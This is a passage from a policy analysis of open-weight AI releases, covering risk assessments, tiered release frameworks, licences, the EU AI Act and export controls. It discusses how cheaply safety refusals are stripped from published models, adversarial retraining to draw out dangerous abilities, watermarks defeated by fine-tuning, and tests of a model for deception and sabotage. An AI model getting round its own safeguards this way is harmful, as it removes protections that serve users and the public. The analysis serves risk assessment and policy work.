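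| | gpt-oss | Inkling | Code World Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | Text | Text, images and audio | Text and code |
| Trained to comply with harmful requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained to be more capable in dangerous fields | Yes | Not reported | No |
| Assumed attacker | Expert with a budget of over $1 million | Not stated | Not an expert in model development |
| Results without refusals | Scores published | Conclusion only | None |

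The row on attackers helps to explain why such assessments are hard to compare. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, finds that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague or unstated. Zhang proposes that they state the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing begins, much as medical researchers register the plan of a drug trial. A developer would then find it harder to choose a weak attacker after seeing worrying results.

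### Compared with what?

The next step is to estimate the release's marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that developers and governments should judge open releases this way. The estimate depends on which models the developer compares the release with, and when.

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss was generally better than that model. Other companies then published Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. According to OpenAI, the new models' results confirmed that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. The abilities of gpt-oss had not changed, but its marginal risk had fallen because competitors had published their models first.

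The comparison wasn't quite equal, since OpenAI didn't retrain its rivals' models or give them the same tools. This probably made the rivals look weaker than they were and overstated the risk gpt-oss added. The company's conclusion is more credible because the bias would have made it harder to reach.

Thinking Machines recognised in its assessment of Inkling that a model can add risk without being the most capable, for example if its vision or the ease of customising it makes a harmful ability easier to use. It still concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because people could already download models that were at least as strong in the dangerous fields.

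That reasoning is better supported for text than for images and audio. The general benchmark table in Inkling's model card includes five other open-weight models, of which three have no vision scores and none has an audio score. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) does include another open-weight model that handles audio, MiMo V2.5, which scored 30.4% on a test of spoken conversation, compared with 54.9% for Inkling-Small. These comparisons suggest that fewer comparable open-weight models were available for images and audio than for text, although they measure ordinary ability and don't show that Inkling is dangerous in audio. A developer therefore can't assume from a model's unremarkable text abilities that a new kind of input adds no risk.

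### Green, yellow and red

A comparison with existing models doesn't tell a developer how much risk is too much. In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI published a framework for making that judgement about the most capable open-weight models. Tse and colleagues ask developers to consider four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and under what controls people will run the model
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm with it, including accidents
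- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. The framework calls for an overall judgement, with no numerical limits and no separate pass mark for each part.

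Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. Publishing the weights removes the host's controls and makes the model available at the same time to ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources comparable to the model developer's.

Invented numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose a host's safeguards let through 5% of attempts at misuse and the model's help makes 2% of those succeed, so one attempt in 1,000 leads to harm. If the same people download the weights and 95% of attempts get through, keeping harm at one in 1,000 requires a model whose help makes only about 0.105% of those succeed. The safe level of capability, measured by this success rate, is therefore 19 times lower.

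The developer then places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies with their safeguards removed | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further precautions | Restrict access or release in stages, for example to vetted researchers or through a hosted service |
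| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

The condition for green is the most useful part of the scheme, because a developer can't meet it by showing that the original model refuses well. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that red has a weakness, because a developer that discovers after publication that a model belongs there can't withdraw the weights. Hosting sites, defenders and others have to respond instead.

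Societal resilience is harder to apply than the other parts. Tse and colleagues write that the same model can be above or below the threshold depending on the society that receives it, but published weights can be downloaded almost everywhere at once. A hospital in a country with weak cybersecurity isn't protected when banks elsewhere patch their systems, so a cautious developer would have to consider the places least able to cope.

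The framework also leaves developers a lot of discretion. Two companies with the same test results could choose different zones, and both, like Z.AI itself, would have a commercial reason to prefer green. The framework presents the two-week delay of GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but doesn't assign the model to a zone. A public account of how Z.AI weighed the four parts for that model would have been a better test of whether the scheme can ever stop a release.

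Tse and colleagues leave out the risk that a model escapes human control, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Thinking Machines Lab, however, tested Inkling for deception and sabotage and found it well below the most capable models.

### Opening a model in stages

A developer that is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can start with limited access and widen it later. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes the basic version, in which trusted partners or the public first use the model through a hosted service. The developer watches for dangerous features, perhaps does more safety training, and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the risk is minimal.

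Thinking Machines proposes a longer path with different work for each group:

1. Defenders use the model early, to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.
2. Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build protective tools.
3. Vetted safety researchers examine its internal workings.
4. The public uses a monitored version, which shows the developer what kinds of misuse to expect.

Thinking Machines would publish a model's weights only when the evidence supports it, and a model it holds back today might become safe to publish after defences improve. A hosted fine-tuning service such as Tinker can serve as a stage between ordinary hosted access and open weights, because the provider keeps control of the model. The company acknowledges that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than prompting alone. It also earns money from Tinker, so it has a financial interest in arguing for this stage, although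 the technical point is sound.

Staged release helps developers find ordinary faults while they can still fix them, and gives defenders time to prepare. It is much less useful for predicting what will happen once the weights are out, because people who want to misuse a model in private have little reason to do so on a monitored service if they expect to be able to download it in a few weeks. Publishing the weights also removes all the developer's controls at once, and no earlier stage can test the effects of that.

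It is also hard to decide how long each stage should last. Defenders need enough time to do something useful, but Thinking Machines also warns that the stages must move quickly, because AI is improving so fast that lessons from an old model soon lose their value. The company hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, what should stop it, or how to measure whether society is ready. Without those answers, a developer under pressure from competitors can call almost any short delay a staged release.

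If something goes wrong after publication, the developer still has a few weak options. It can halt downloads, and the UK AI Security Institute also suggests publishing a safer replacement so that fewer people want the old version. Both would work better on honest users than on attackers.

### What testers miss

Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can reveal a dangerous AI system but "cannot show that it is safe". If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, it may be unable to give that help, or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt or train it. According to Zhang, Anthropic tested its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 extensively and still could not confidently rule out that it might help a moderately well-funded state develop weapons of mass destruction.

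The problem is worse for published weights because so many people can keep trying. Suppose each approach has an independent 1% chance of bringing out some dangerous ability. A laboratory that tries 20 approaches has an 18% chance of finding it. If outsiders try 1,000 over the following years, they are almost certain to find it. Real approaches aren't independent, and most people who download a model aren't looking for anything dangerous, but the laboratory still has to judge from a few weeks of testing what outsiders might find over years.

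Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training data was small and left out important skills, the tools they gave the model were simple, and they didn't try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But they had OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers could match in 2025. Their estimate was probably high for what an attacker could do in the first months and may become too low as methods improve and spread.

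Outsiders keep learning about a model after its release. On 29 October 2026, about two months after Z.AI published GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page listed a new report showing that the model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. A general benchmark score doesn't reveal this sort of specific, practical use, and the finding came too late to affect the decision to publish. It doesn't prove that Z.AI's tests had failed, because Z.AI already knew that GLM-5.3 was good at this kind of work.

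According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, it is still unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering. Until someone works that out, a developer should leave a margin between the capabilities its testers drew out of the model and the level it considers too dangerous. A score just below that level in a short test does not leave enough margin. The developer can also publish the scores of the model's retrained versions, as OpenAI did, so that others can judge the margin.

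### Many small steps

Better testing would not stop small increases in risk from compounding. If ten releases each raise the existing risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%.

Comparing every release with the same baseline would reveal the cumulative increase. Suppose no release may add more than 10%. If each developer compares its model with the previous one, all ten releases pass, because each adds only 5%. If they compare with the original baseline instead, the second release already breaks the rule, because $1.05^2$ is 1.1025, an increase of 10.25%.

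The actual comparisons form a chain of this kind. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Kimi K2 and other models and found little added risk. Meta found the same when it compared Code World Model with gpt-oss and others, and Thinking Machines Lab reached a similar conclusion after comparing Inkling with the open-weight models of mid-2026. Over roughly the same year, open-weight models went from failing every simulated network attack in OpenAI's tests to completing one of ten attempts in the British and American tests of Kimi K3. The networks were different, so this is only a rough measure of progress, and most of the progress came from other models. Even so, the open-weight models available for comparison were far more dangerous in July 2026 than when OpenAI made its comparison in August 2025.

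Wallace and colleagues foresaw this and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases, none of which stands out, doesn't gradually reach a dangerous level. OpenAI applied such a check to gpt-oss, whose retrained version had to stay below the "High" threshold however capable competing models were. In its published reasoning about Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab relies mainly on the comparison with other models and names no capability level at which it would refuse to publish, although it says its approach will have to change as its models approach the frontier. Tse and colleagues combine red lines with a regular review of whether the total has grown enough to change the threshold.

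Unlike a comparison with existing models, an absolute limit can require a developer to withhold a model even though equally dangerous ones are already available. This gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Withholding a model would matter most if the developer were the first to reach the limit. Wallace and colleagues expected that, if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might eventually reach the "High" threshold. A developer that kept to its limit would then have to stop publishing new models or find safeguards that survive retraining.

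## What does a permissive licence allow, and can any licence limit misuse?

A developer that publishes a model's weights also chooses the terms for using them. Many developers choose licences written for ordinary software, which place almost no conditions on users. Others write their own licences with lists of banned uses, as Google and Meta did for their Gemma and Llama models. In 2026 both companies released multimodal models under an ordinary software licence instead. Stricter terms give a developer some legal grounds to act against misuse, but there is little sign that they have stopped people from removing safety tuning.

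### What Apache 2.0 and MIT allow

*The Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004), which the Apache Software Foundation wrote for software, lets anyone copy, modify, distribute and sublicense a work worldwide and free of charge. This copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable". The licence also covers any of the developer's patents that a user would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent licence.

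The Apache licence's conditions apply only to people who pass the work on. They must include the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing credits, but they may put their own modifications under different terms. Someone who removes the refusals from an Apache-licensed model and posts the result must therefore disclose that they changed the files, but not what the change does. They don't have to disclose anything if they keep the modified model to themselves.

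The MIT licence is only a few sentences long. As reproduced in *MIT License*, in SPDX's catalogue of standard licences, it lets anyone use, modify, publish and sell the work if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. It doesn't require them to mark changes, and it doesn't mention patents or whether the developer can withdraw the permission.

Neither licence bans harmful uses or the removal of safety tuning. Fraud committed with an Apache-licensed model is still a crime, but it doesn't breach the licence. Both licences disclaim nearly all of the developer's liability. A developer that later decides an Apache-licensed model is too dangerous can put the next version under stricter terms, but everyone who has the old weights keeps the right to use, change and share them.

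### Licences that ban harmful uses

Responsible-AI licences, often called RAIL, grant broad permission to use a model but ban listed uses, and anyone who shares the model or a derivative has to pass the bans on. The BigScience project wrote one for its text-only model BLOOM. Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion had a similar licence, which banned using the model to exploit or harm minors. Even so, Casper and colleagues list Stable Diffusion among the generators prominently used for deepfakes.

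Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), which covers its multimodal Llama 4 models, makes compliance with a use policy a condition of the licence. If a user breaches any term, Meta can end the licence, and the user must then delete the model. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out need separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Anyone who publishes a model built from Llama 4 must start its name with "Llama".

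Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* bans uses involving crimes and weapons, and also bans intentionally removing "usage restrictions or other safety measures". Read literally, this stops researchers from removing a model's refusals in order to measure what it can do without them. According to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta invites researchers to ask permission for prohibited uses and considers requests case by case.

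The policy also withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from European Union residents and companies based there. They may use a product someone else has built on the models, but may not download the weights and build their own. A post in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, cites this exclusion as a reason to stop calling Llama open source.

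Google's older Gemma models have comparable terms. The *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) require anyone who shares a model to make Google's use restrictions an enforceable part of their agreement with the next user. The terms also count some models trained on Gemma's output as derivatives. If Google ends the licence because of a breach, the user must delete every copy.

Google dropped these terms for Gemma 4, which it released under Apache 2.0 in April 2026. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), said developers could now build without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Meta followed on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, also under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer* (2026). Saini's *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (2026) quotes Amanda Brock, head of the open-technology organisation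 OpenUK, calling Meta's new terms "markedly different from Llama". Meta also planned to publish the weights of its more capable Muse Spark 1.2, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

The table compares the licences of six multimodal model families.

| Model | Released | Licence | Does the licence ban harmful uses? | Can the developer end it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
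| Inkling | July 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No | No |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No | No |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | No | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Modified MIT | No | Not stated |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Llama 4 Community License | Yes | Yes, after a breach |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | Gemma Terms of Use | Yes | Yes, after a breach |

A custom licence isn't necessarily about safety. Willison (2026) records that Moonshot AI's only change to the MIT licence for Kimi K2.5 was to require large businesses to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, Moonshot also requires hosting businesses with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to sign a separate agreement. Mistral's published licence for its coding model Devstral 2 excludes companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. These clauses protect the developer's income, and none would apply to a criminal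 working alone.

### Inkling's second set of terms

Thinking Machines Lab lists Inkling's licence simply as Apache 2.0, which grants a permanent right to use the weights for anything. But on the day of the release it also published a use policy that bans a long list of uses. It says the policy binds anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the weights or any modified version of them. It also reserves the right to change the list at any time and treats continued use as acceptance.

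On Hugging Face's page for *Inkling*, a user pointed out the conflict and suggested that the company either add a NOTICE file about the extra terms or drop the Apache label. Adding a NOTICE file wouldn't work, because under Apache 2.0 the file is for information only and can't change the licence.

Whether the policy binds someone probably depends on how they got the model. Customers of the company's Tinker service have accepted its terms and can lose their accounts. Other hosts have their own contracts; NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* (2026), for example, puts use of the hosted model under NVIDIA's agreements and lists the policy only as a reference. Google makes a similar distinction for Gemma 4. According to a reply in Dawid_M's thread *GEMMA API. Important question* on Google's developer forum, people who use the model through Google's servers must follow Google's prohibited-use policy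 as well as its service terms.

The case is harder for people who download Inkling from the company's own page, because Thinking Machines Lab could argue that they accepted a second contract by downloading the weights. A court would probably ask whether they had clear notice of the policy and agreed to it. If they had, breaking the policy would be a breach of contract but probably not copyright infringement, because the company can't revoke the Apache permission.

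The policy is weakest against people who get the weights from someone else. For example, the user xlr8harder had a mirror of *Inkling* online by 17 July, two days after the release. According to the mirror's page, the original had neither a NOTICE file nor a separate licence file, and xlr8harder added the full Apache text. Someone who downloads this copy never has to accept the policy, and under Apache 2.0 they receive permission directly from the copyright owner. The page showed only 25 downloads in a month, so few people seem to have used the mirror, but it is available to anyone who objects to the policy.

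It's also unclear whether the policy bans all removal of safety measures. One sentence prohibits removing them and using the model for prohibited purposes, which could mean that removal is banned in itself or only when it serves such a purpose. On the broader reading, an independent laboratory would break the policy if it suppressed Inkling's refusals in order to test the company's safety claims.

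According to the copy of Meta's model card that arpecious posted in *Optime 30B*, Muse Glimmer is under Apache 2.0 and also has a usage policy. The card lists any use "prohibited by the Apache 2.0 License terms" as out of scope, but those terms don't prohibit any particular use.

### Has anyone enforced these terms?

No developer is publicly known to have sued someone for removing a published model's safety tuning. Meta did act against copying in March 2023, when it sent GitHub a copyright notice to take down a program for downloading leaked copies of the first LLaMA model, which was text-only. The leaked weights continued to circulate.

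Developers may also send private warnings that outsiders don't see, but the thousands of stripped models openly listed on Hugging Face suggest that they don't do so often. Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the stripped models in the Financial Times' test, both had restrictive terms. Gemma 4, which a developer says he also stripped, has a permissive licence. These cases show that restrictive terms didn't prevent removal, but they are too few to show whether such terms deter anyone.

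Enforcement is lacking partly because developers rarely see a breach. Meta says it can't view the inputs or outputs of downloaded Llama models. In its older terms, Google reserves the right to restrict misuse of Gemma "remotely or otherwise", but in practice it can do so only on a hosted service.

A second difficulty is that lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them. If it doesn't, a developer has to rely on a contract, which is hard to enforce against someone who never agreed to it.

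### What hosting sites can do

Hosting sites can remove a model under their own rules, even if nobody has breached its licence. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a text-only model trained on posts from a forum known for racist abuse, even though the model it was based on had an Apache licence.

Hosts are therefore better placed than developers to limit casual access, but they have to find the models first. Casper and colleagues report that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break their content policies, because there are so many models and new ones arrive constantly. Google counts more than 100,000 variants of Gemma alone. Testing each one for dangerous behaviour would be expensive, and hosts may learn little about what a model does from its label.

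Hosts also have to decide what counts as a violation. Many stripped models are openly advertised, which suggests that Hugging Face doesn't delete models just because their refusals have been removed. That is defensible, since security researchers also use such models, but it means that hosting rules offer little protection against this kind of derivative. Tse and colleagues add that people often leave out the original restrictions when they upload derivatives, so the next user may not know that they exist.

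### Tracing a derivative to its source

A developer that wants to act against a derivative of its model may first have to prove where the derivative came from. One way is to put a watermark, an identifying signal, in the model before release. The signal can be in the model's output, in an unusual response to a particular input or in a faint pattern across the weights. Some output watermarks depend on the software that selects each word, so a person running the model can turn them off. Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but no method reliably survives everything people do to published models. According to Casper and colleagues, compression, further training and merging with another model can make current watermarks for attributing content undetectable.

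The other way is to compare the weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a stripped copy's billions of weights remain close to its parent's. Models trained separately don't have such similar weights, even if they share the same design. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use this difference to judge whether two models were trained independently. Testing one pair takes little computing.

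Mapping a whole hosting site is much harder, because it would take millions of comparisons, and users may upload thousands of new models each day. The methods also have trouble with models merged from several parents and with people who deliberately hide a model's origin. They work less well on a model trained to imitate another's answers, because the two may not share any weights. But a developer investigating one suspicious model only has to compare it with a few likely parents, which is feasible now.

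Tracing a stripped model to its parent is often unnecessary, because users are drawn partly by knowing which model it came from, and its maker therefore has a reason to name the parent. Even a perfect trace wouldn't identify the person who altered the model. If the parent has an Apache licence, proving the connection doesn't give its developer a claim, because the licence allowed the alteration.

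Developers don't seem to have made tracing derivatives of their models a priority. Casper and colleagues examined the documents for 16 popular or often misused model families, including image and video generators, and found no mention of methods for doing this. Some developers may use such methods without disclosing them.

### Lighter duties under the EU AI Act

A licence can also change a developer's obligations under European law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to do four main things:

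- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

The Act waives the first two for a model under a free and open-source licence if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The copyright policy and the training summary are still required. The five-page form on Inkling's training data is one such summary.

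To qualify, the licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence fails this test if it allows only non-commercial use or sets limits based on the number of users. Llama 4's limit of 700 million users would therefore disqualify it, and Kimi K3's separate agreement for large hosting businesses probably would too. The Commission does allow narrow, proportionate restrictions that protect public safety.

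Thinking Machines Lab could lose the lighter duties if its use policy is a condition of using Inkling, because the policy bans many things that aren't narrow threats to public safety, such as spam and unlicensed professional advice. If the policy isn't a condition, Inkling is under Apache 2.0 and the policy has little force against downloaders.

The licence doesn't reduce the duties for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. A common estimate of the number is:

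$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

$N$ is the number of parameters active for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For Inkling, 41 billion active parameters and 10 trillion tokens give about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$, a quarter of the threshold. It would reach the threshold at about 41 trillion tokens. The form gives 10 trillion only as a minimum for text and measures other material in other units, so it doesn't show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

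As Tse and colleagues summarise the rules, developers of open models with systemic risk must evaluate the models, run adversarial tests, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Developers can run the tests before release, but to track incidents afterwards they have to rely on reports from victims, hosts and researchers.

### What the Act means for someone who modifies a model

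Most people who fine-tune a model don't take on its developer's duties. Tse and colleagues write that someone who modifies a model becomes its "provider" once the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test in the Commission's guidelines is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

Removing refusals takes far less computing than that. For the larger gpt-oss model, a third of the original training would be 700,000 chip-hours. The $500 of computing that removed most of Kimi K2.5's refusals would buy about 170 chip-hours at $3 each. These are different models, but the gap is so large that this hardly affects the comparison. A test based on computing therefore misses a cheap change that can make a model much more dangerous. A regulator could still argue that the change significantly altered the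 model's systemic risk, but Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model for harmful purposes.

A company that puts a modified model into a product has clearer obligations. It must follow the Act's rules for that product, which are strict for uses such as hiring or credit decisions, and comply with the model's licence. The Apache licence mostly requires the company to keep notices and mark changes. With Gemma 3, the company has to write Google's restrictions into its own customers' agreements.

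### Are restrictive terms worth having?

The best argument for restrictive terms is that some misusers are easy to identify and have something to lose. Suppose a company sells an app that makes sexual images of people without their consent, using a model whose licence bans this. The model's developer could end the company's licence, demand that it delete the model and ask its hosting provider to stop serving the model. Under an Apache licence, the developer would have to leave the matter to the police, the victims or the host. Google gave up the power to enforce such a ban when it released Gemma 4 under Apache, and because that licence is irrevocable, it can't regain that power over the copies already released.

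Terms can also state a norm that cooperative people follow. The user immanuelpeter published the image-processing part of Muse Glimmer (*Muse Glimmer Vision*) with both Meta's usage policy and the Apache licence. A norm can also appear outside a licence or usage policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) lists models released without use policies, including one whose developer warns in the model card against "human-facing interactions without further guardrails".

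Licence restrictions mainly burden people who obey them. European developers can't build directly on Llama 4's multimodal models, however harmless their plans. An electricity company can't use Llama to help run its grid, even if it has government certification for critical infrastructure. In April 2025 Willison wrote that Llama's licence was limiting enough to be the deciding factor in choosing another model. Someone planning a fraud or a cyberattack is already risking prison and is unlikely to be put off by a breach of contract.

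Many of the bans also repeat existing law. Thinking Machines Lab's policy, for instance, forbids building facial-recognition databases by scraping images from the internet, which the EU AI Act already prohibits. Such a clause mostly allows the developer to complain as well, which is useful only if the developer is willing to pay for a case that earns it nothing.

Restrictive terms are therefore more useful against businesses than against anonymous individuals, and they only help when the developer enforces them. Prohibiting a short list of serious harms in the licence itself would keep most of that benefit without excluding whole regions or industries. But it wouldn't make an open-weight model's refusals harder to remove, so a developer that considers a model too dangerous to publish under Apache 2.0 has no good reason to publish it under a strict licence.

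## What have governments done, and what do the opposing sides want?

A licence leaves the decision to publish a model with its developer. Governments can take over part of that decision by requiring tests, blocking releases or controlling exports. By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three bills that would create such powers, and China had drafted export controls that could affect new open-weight releases. The opposing sides disagree mainly about whether a government should be able to stop a particular release, and on what evidence. Few people in the debate want to ban published weights altogether.

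### American policy since 2024

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting models with published weights. It recommended that the government keep monitoring them and prepare to act if the evidence changed. NTIA also saw a risk that foreign developers could learn from the design and training of published models, which might undercut American limits on chip exports. Leading labs had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's text-only Llama 2 to build models of similar ability.

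In January 2025 the Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but not on published weights. The Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. Its July AI Action Plan called open models strategically valuable for innovation, academic research and global adoption, according to State of AI, an annual review of the field.

A year later the government showed how much power it has over hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed off for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's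 *Model Panic*.

In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the best American ones, and reports followed that the administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare, which also mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Officials complained mainly about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A commentary in Tech Policy Press describes the threatened restrictions as retaliation for alleged distillation of closed American models. This dispute over copying has little to do with whether anyone can remove a model's refusals.

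By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Department of Energy had also started an initiative to promote open-weight models.

### Three bills, and why timing matters

The bills put forward by December cover dangerous models in general. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

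| Bill | Who would test the models | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards |

The regulator could use these powers to order a company to switch off a hosted model at any time, but it could keep weights private only by acting before release. MONITOR's approval requirement and SAFE's tests before deployment would both apply early enough to do that. SAFE would also allow emergency halting orders almost immediately, which might stop a planned release.

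Most of SAFE's other measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, the open models available then would match closed models released 11 to 14 months after it became law. Many of the models the bill is meant to cover could be public before the rules begin.

SAFE would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Courts might have to decide whether this liability extends to models that someone else has retrained. If so, it could deter developers from publishing weights even without a ban. Otherwise, victims would have to pursue the person who retrained the model, if they could find that person.

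None of the bills gives an American regulator much power over a company in Beijing that wants to post its model's weights. The regulator could pressure American businesses that host or use the model, but people in other countries could still download it.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or API. The American order in June treated that kind of access as an export.

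Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

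The weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available, but a Chinese lab might need permission to publish a more capable successor. Under the draft's wording, simplified licensing could be a formality or a way for the state to hold back the best models. The first few licence decisions will be better evidence of how it works in practice.

This matters to countries that build on other people's weights. That month the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which analyzes what a Chinese retreat would mean for these countries' "AI sovereignty", or their ability to build and control their own AI. CNAS reads the draft as a sign that Beijing's policy may be shifting.

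An index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China gives an idea of how many countries depend on open weights. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter post by one of the index's compilers, counts 50 language-model projects. Of the 40 that disclose how they build their models, 17 start from scratch, 19 build on existing open weights and 4 do both. So 23 of the 40 (58%) rely at least partly on somebody else's weights. Some of those weights are probably American or European, so fewer projects would be affected if only Chinese developers pulled back from open release.

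These projects would keep the models they already have but stop getting better ones. They would then have to find another open model, pay for a closed one or train their own. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, warns European governments that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically replaces one dependency with another. The warning holds for future versions, but this dependency is milder than that of renting a hosted model.

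### What export controls can reach

An export control requires whoever holds a product or technology to get permission before sending it abroad or sharing it with foreigners. Once weights are public, nobody can ask for permission on behalf of everyone who has a copy. Khawam thinks controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The table lists the main candidates.

| Target | What a government can do | What remains out of reach |
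|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Refuse licences to sell or rent them | Models that developers have already trained |
| Unpublished weights | Require a licence before release | Developers in other countries |
| Hosted models | Order the provider to cut off users | Similar models that people can download |
| Sites and companies that host published weights | Sanction them or make them liable | Private copies and foreign hosts |
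| Downloaded copies | Prosecute crimes that people commit with them | Nearly all private use |

Chips are the most promising target for restrictions, because developers need many to train a model and users need some to run a large one. At half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so a shortage of chips would limit how many copies a foreign army or company could run at once. A shortage would do little to limit the use of a model that fits on a laptop. Companies can also rent chips that they aren't allowed to buy, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on such remote access by Chinese companies, as CNAS notes.

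Requiring an export licence for open releases themselves would have a much larger side effect, because it would in practice ban publishing the weights. According to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would destroy open access. The requirement would also do little about domestic misuse.

### Publish by default

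Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until resigning on 12 November, was the best-known opponent of the proposed ban. He said in an interview that the United States should not ban Chinese open models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, signed the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 2 August it had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

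The signers argue that open weights cut costs, strengthen competition and free customers from depending on a single supplier. On safety, they argue that if society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure, and outsiders can't see when one goes wrong. They also say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They acknowledge that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

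June's shutdown is good evidence for part of this. Customers all over the world lost access to two leading models because of one government letter, which couldn't have happened to people running their own copies. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help, and that supports the point about defenders.

The wider claim about power holds only if open models stay close enough to closed ones to give customers a real alternative, and if the few companies that can afford to train such models keep publishing them. It also depends on who can run the weights. Dong and colleagues found that, among research institutions, use of the largest open models was even more concentrated than use of closed ones.

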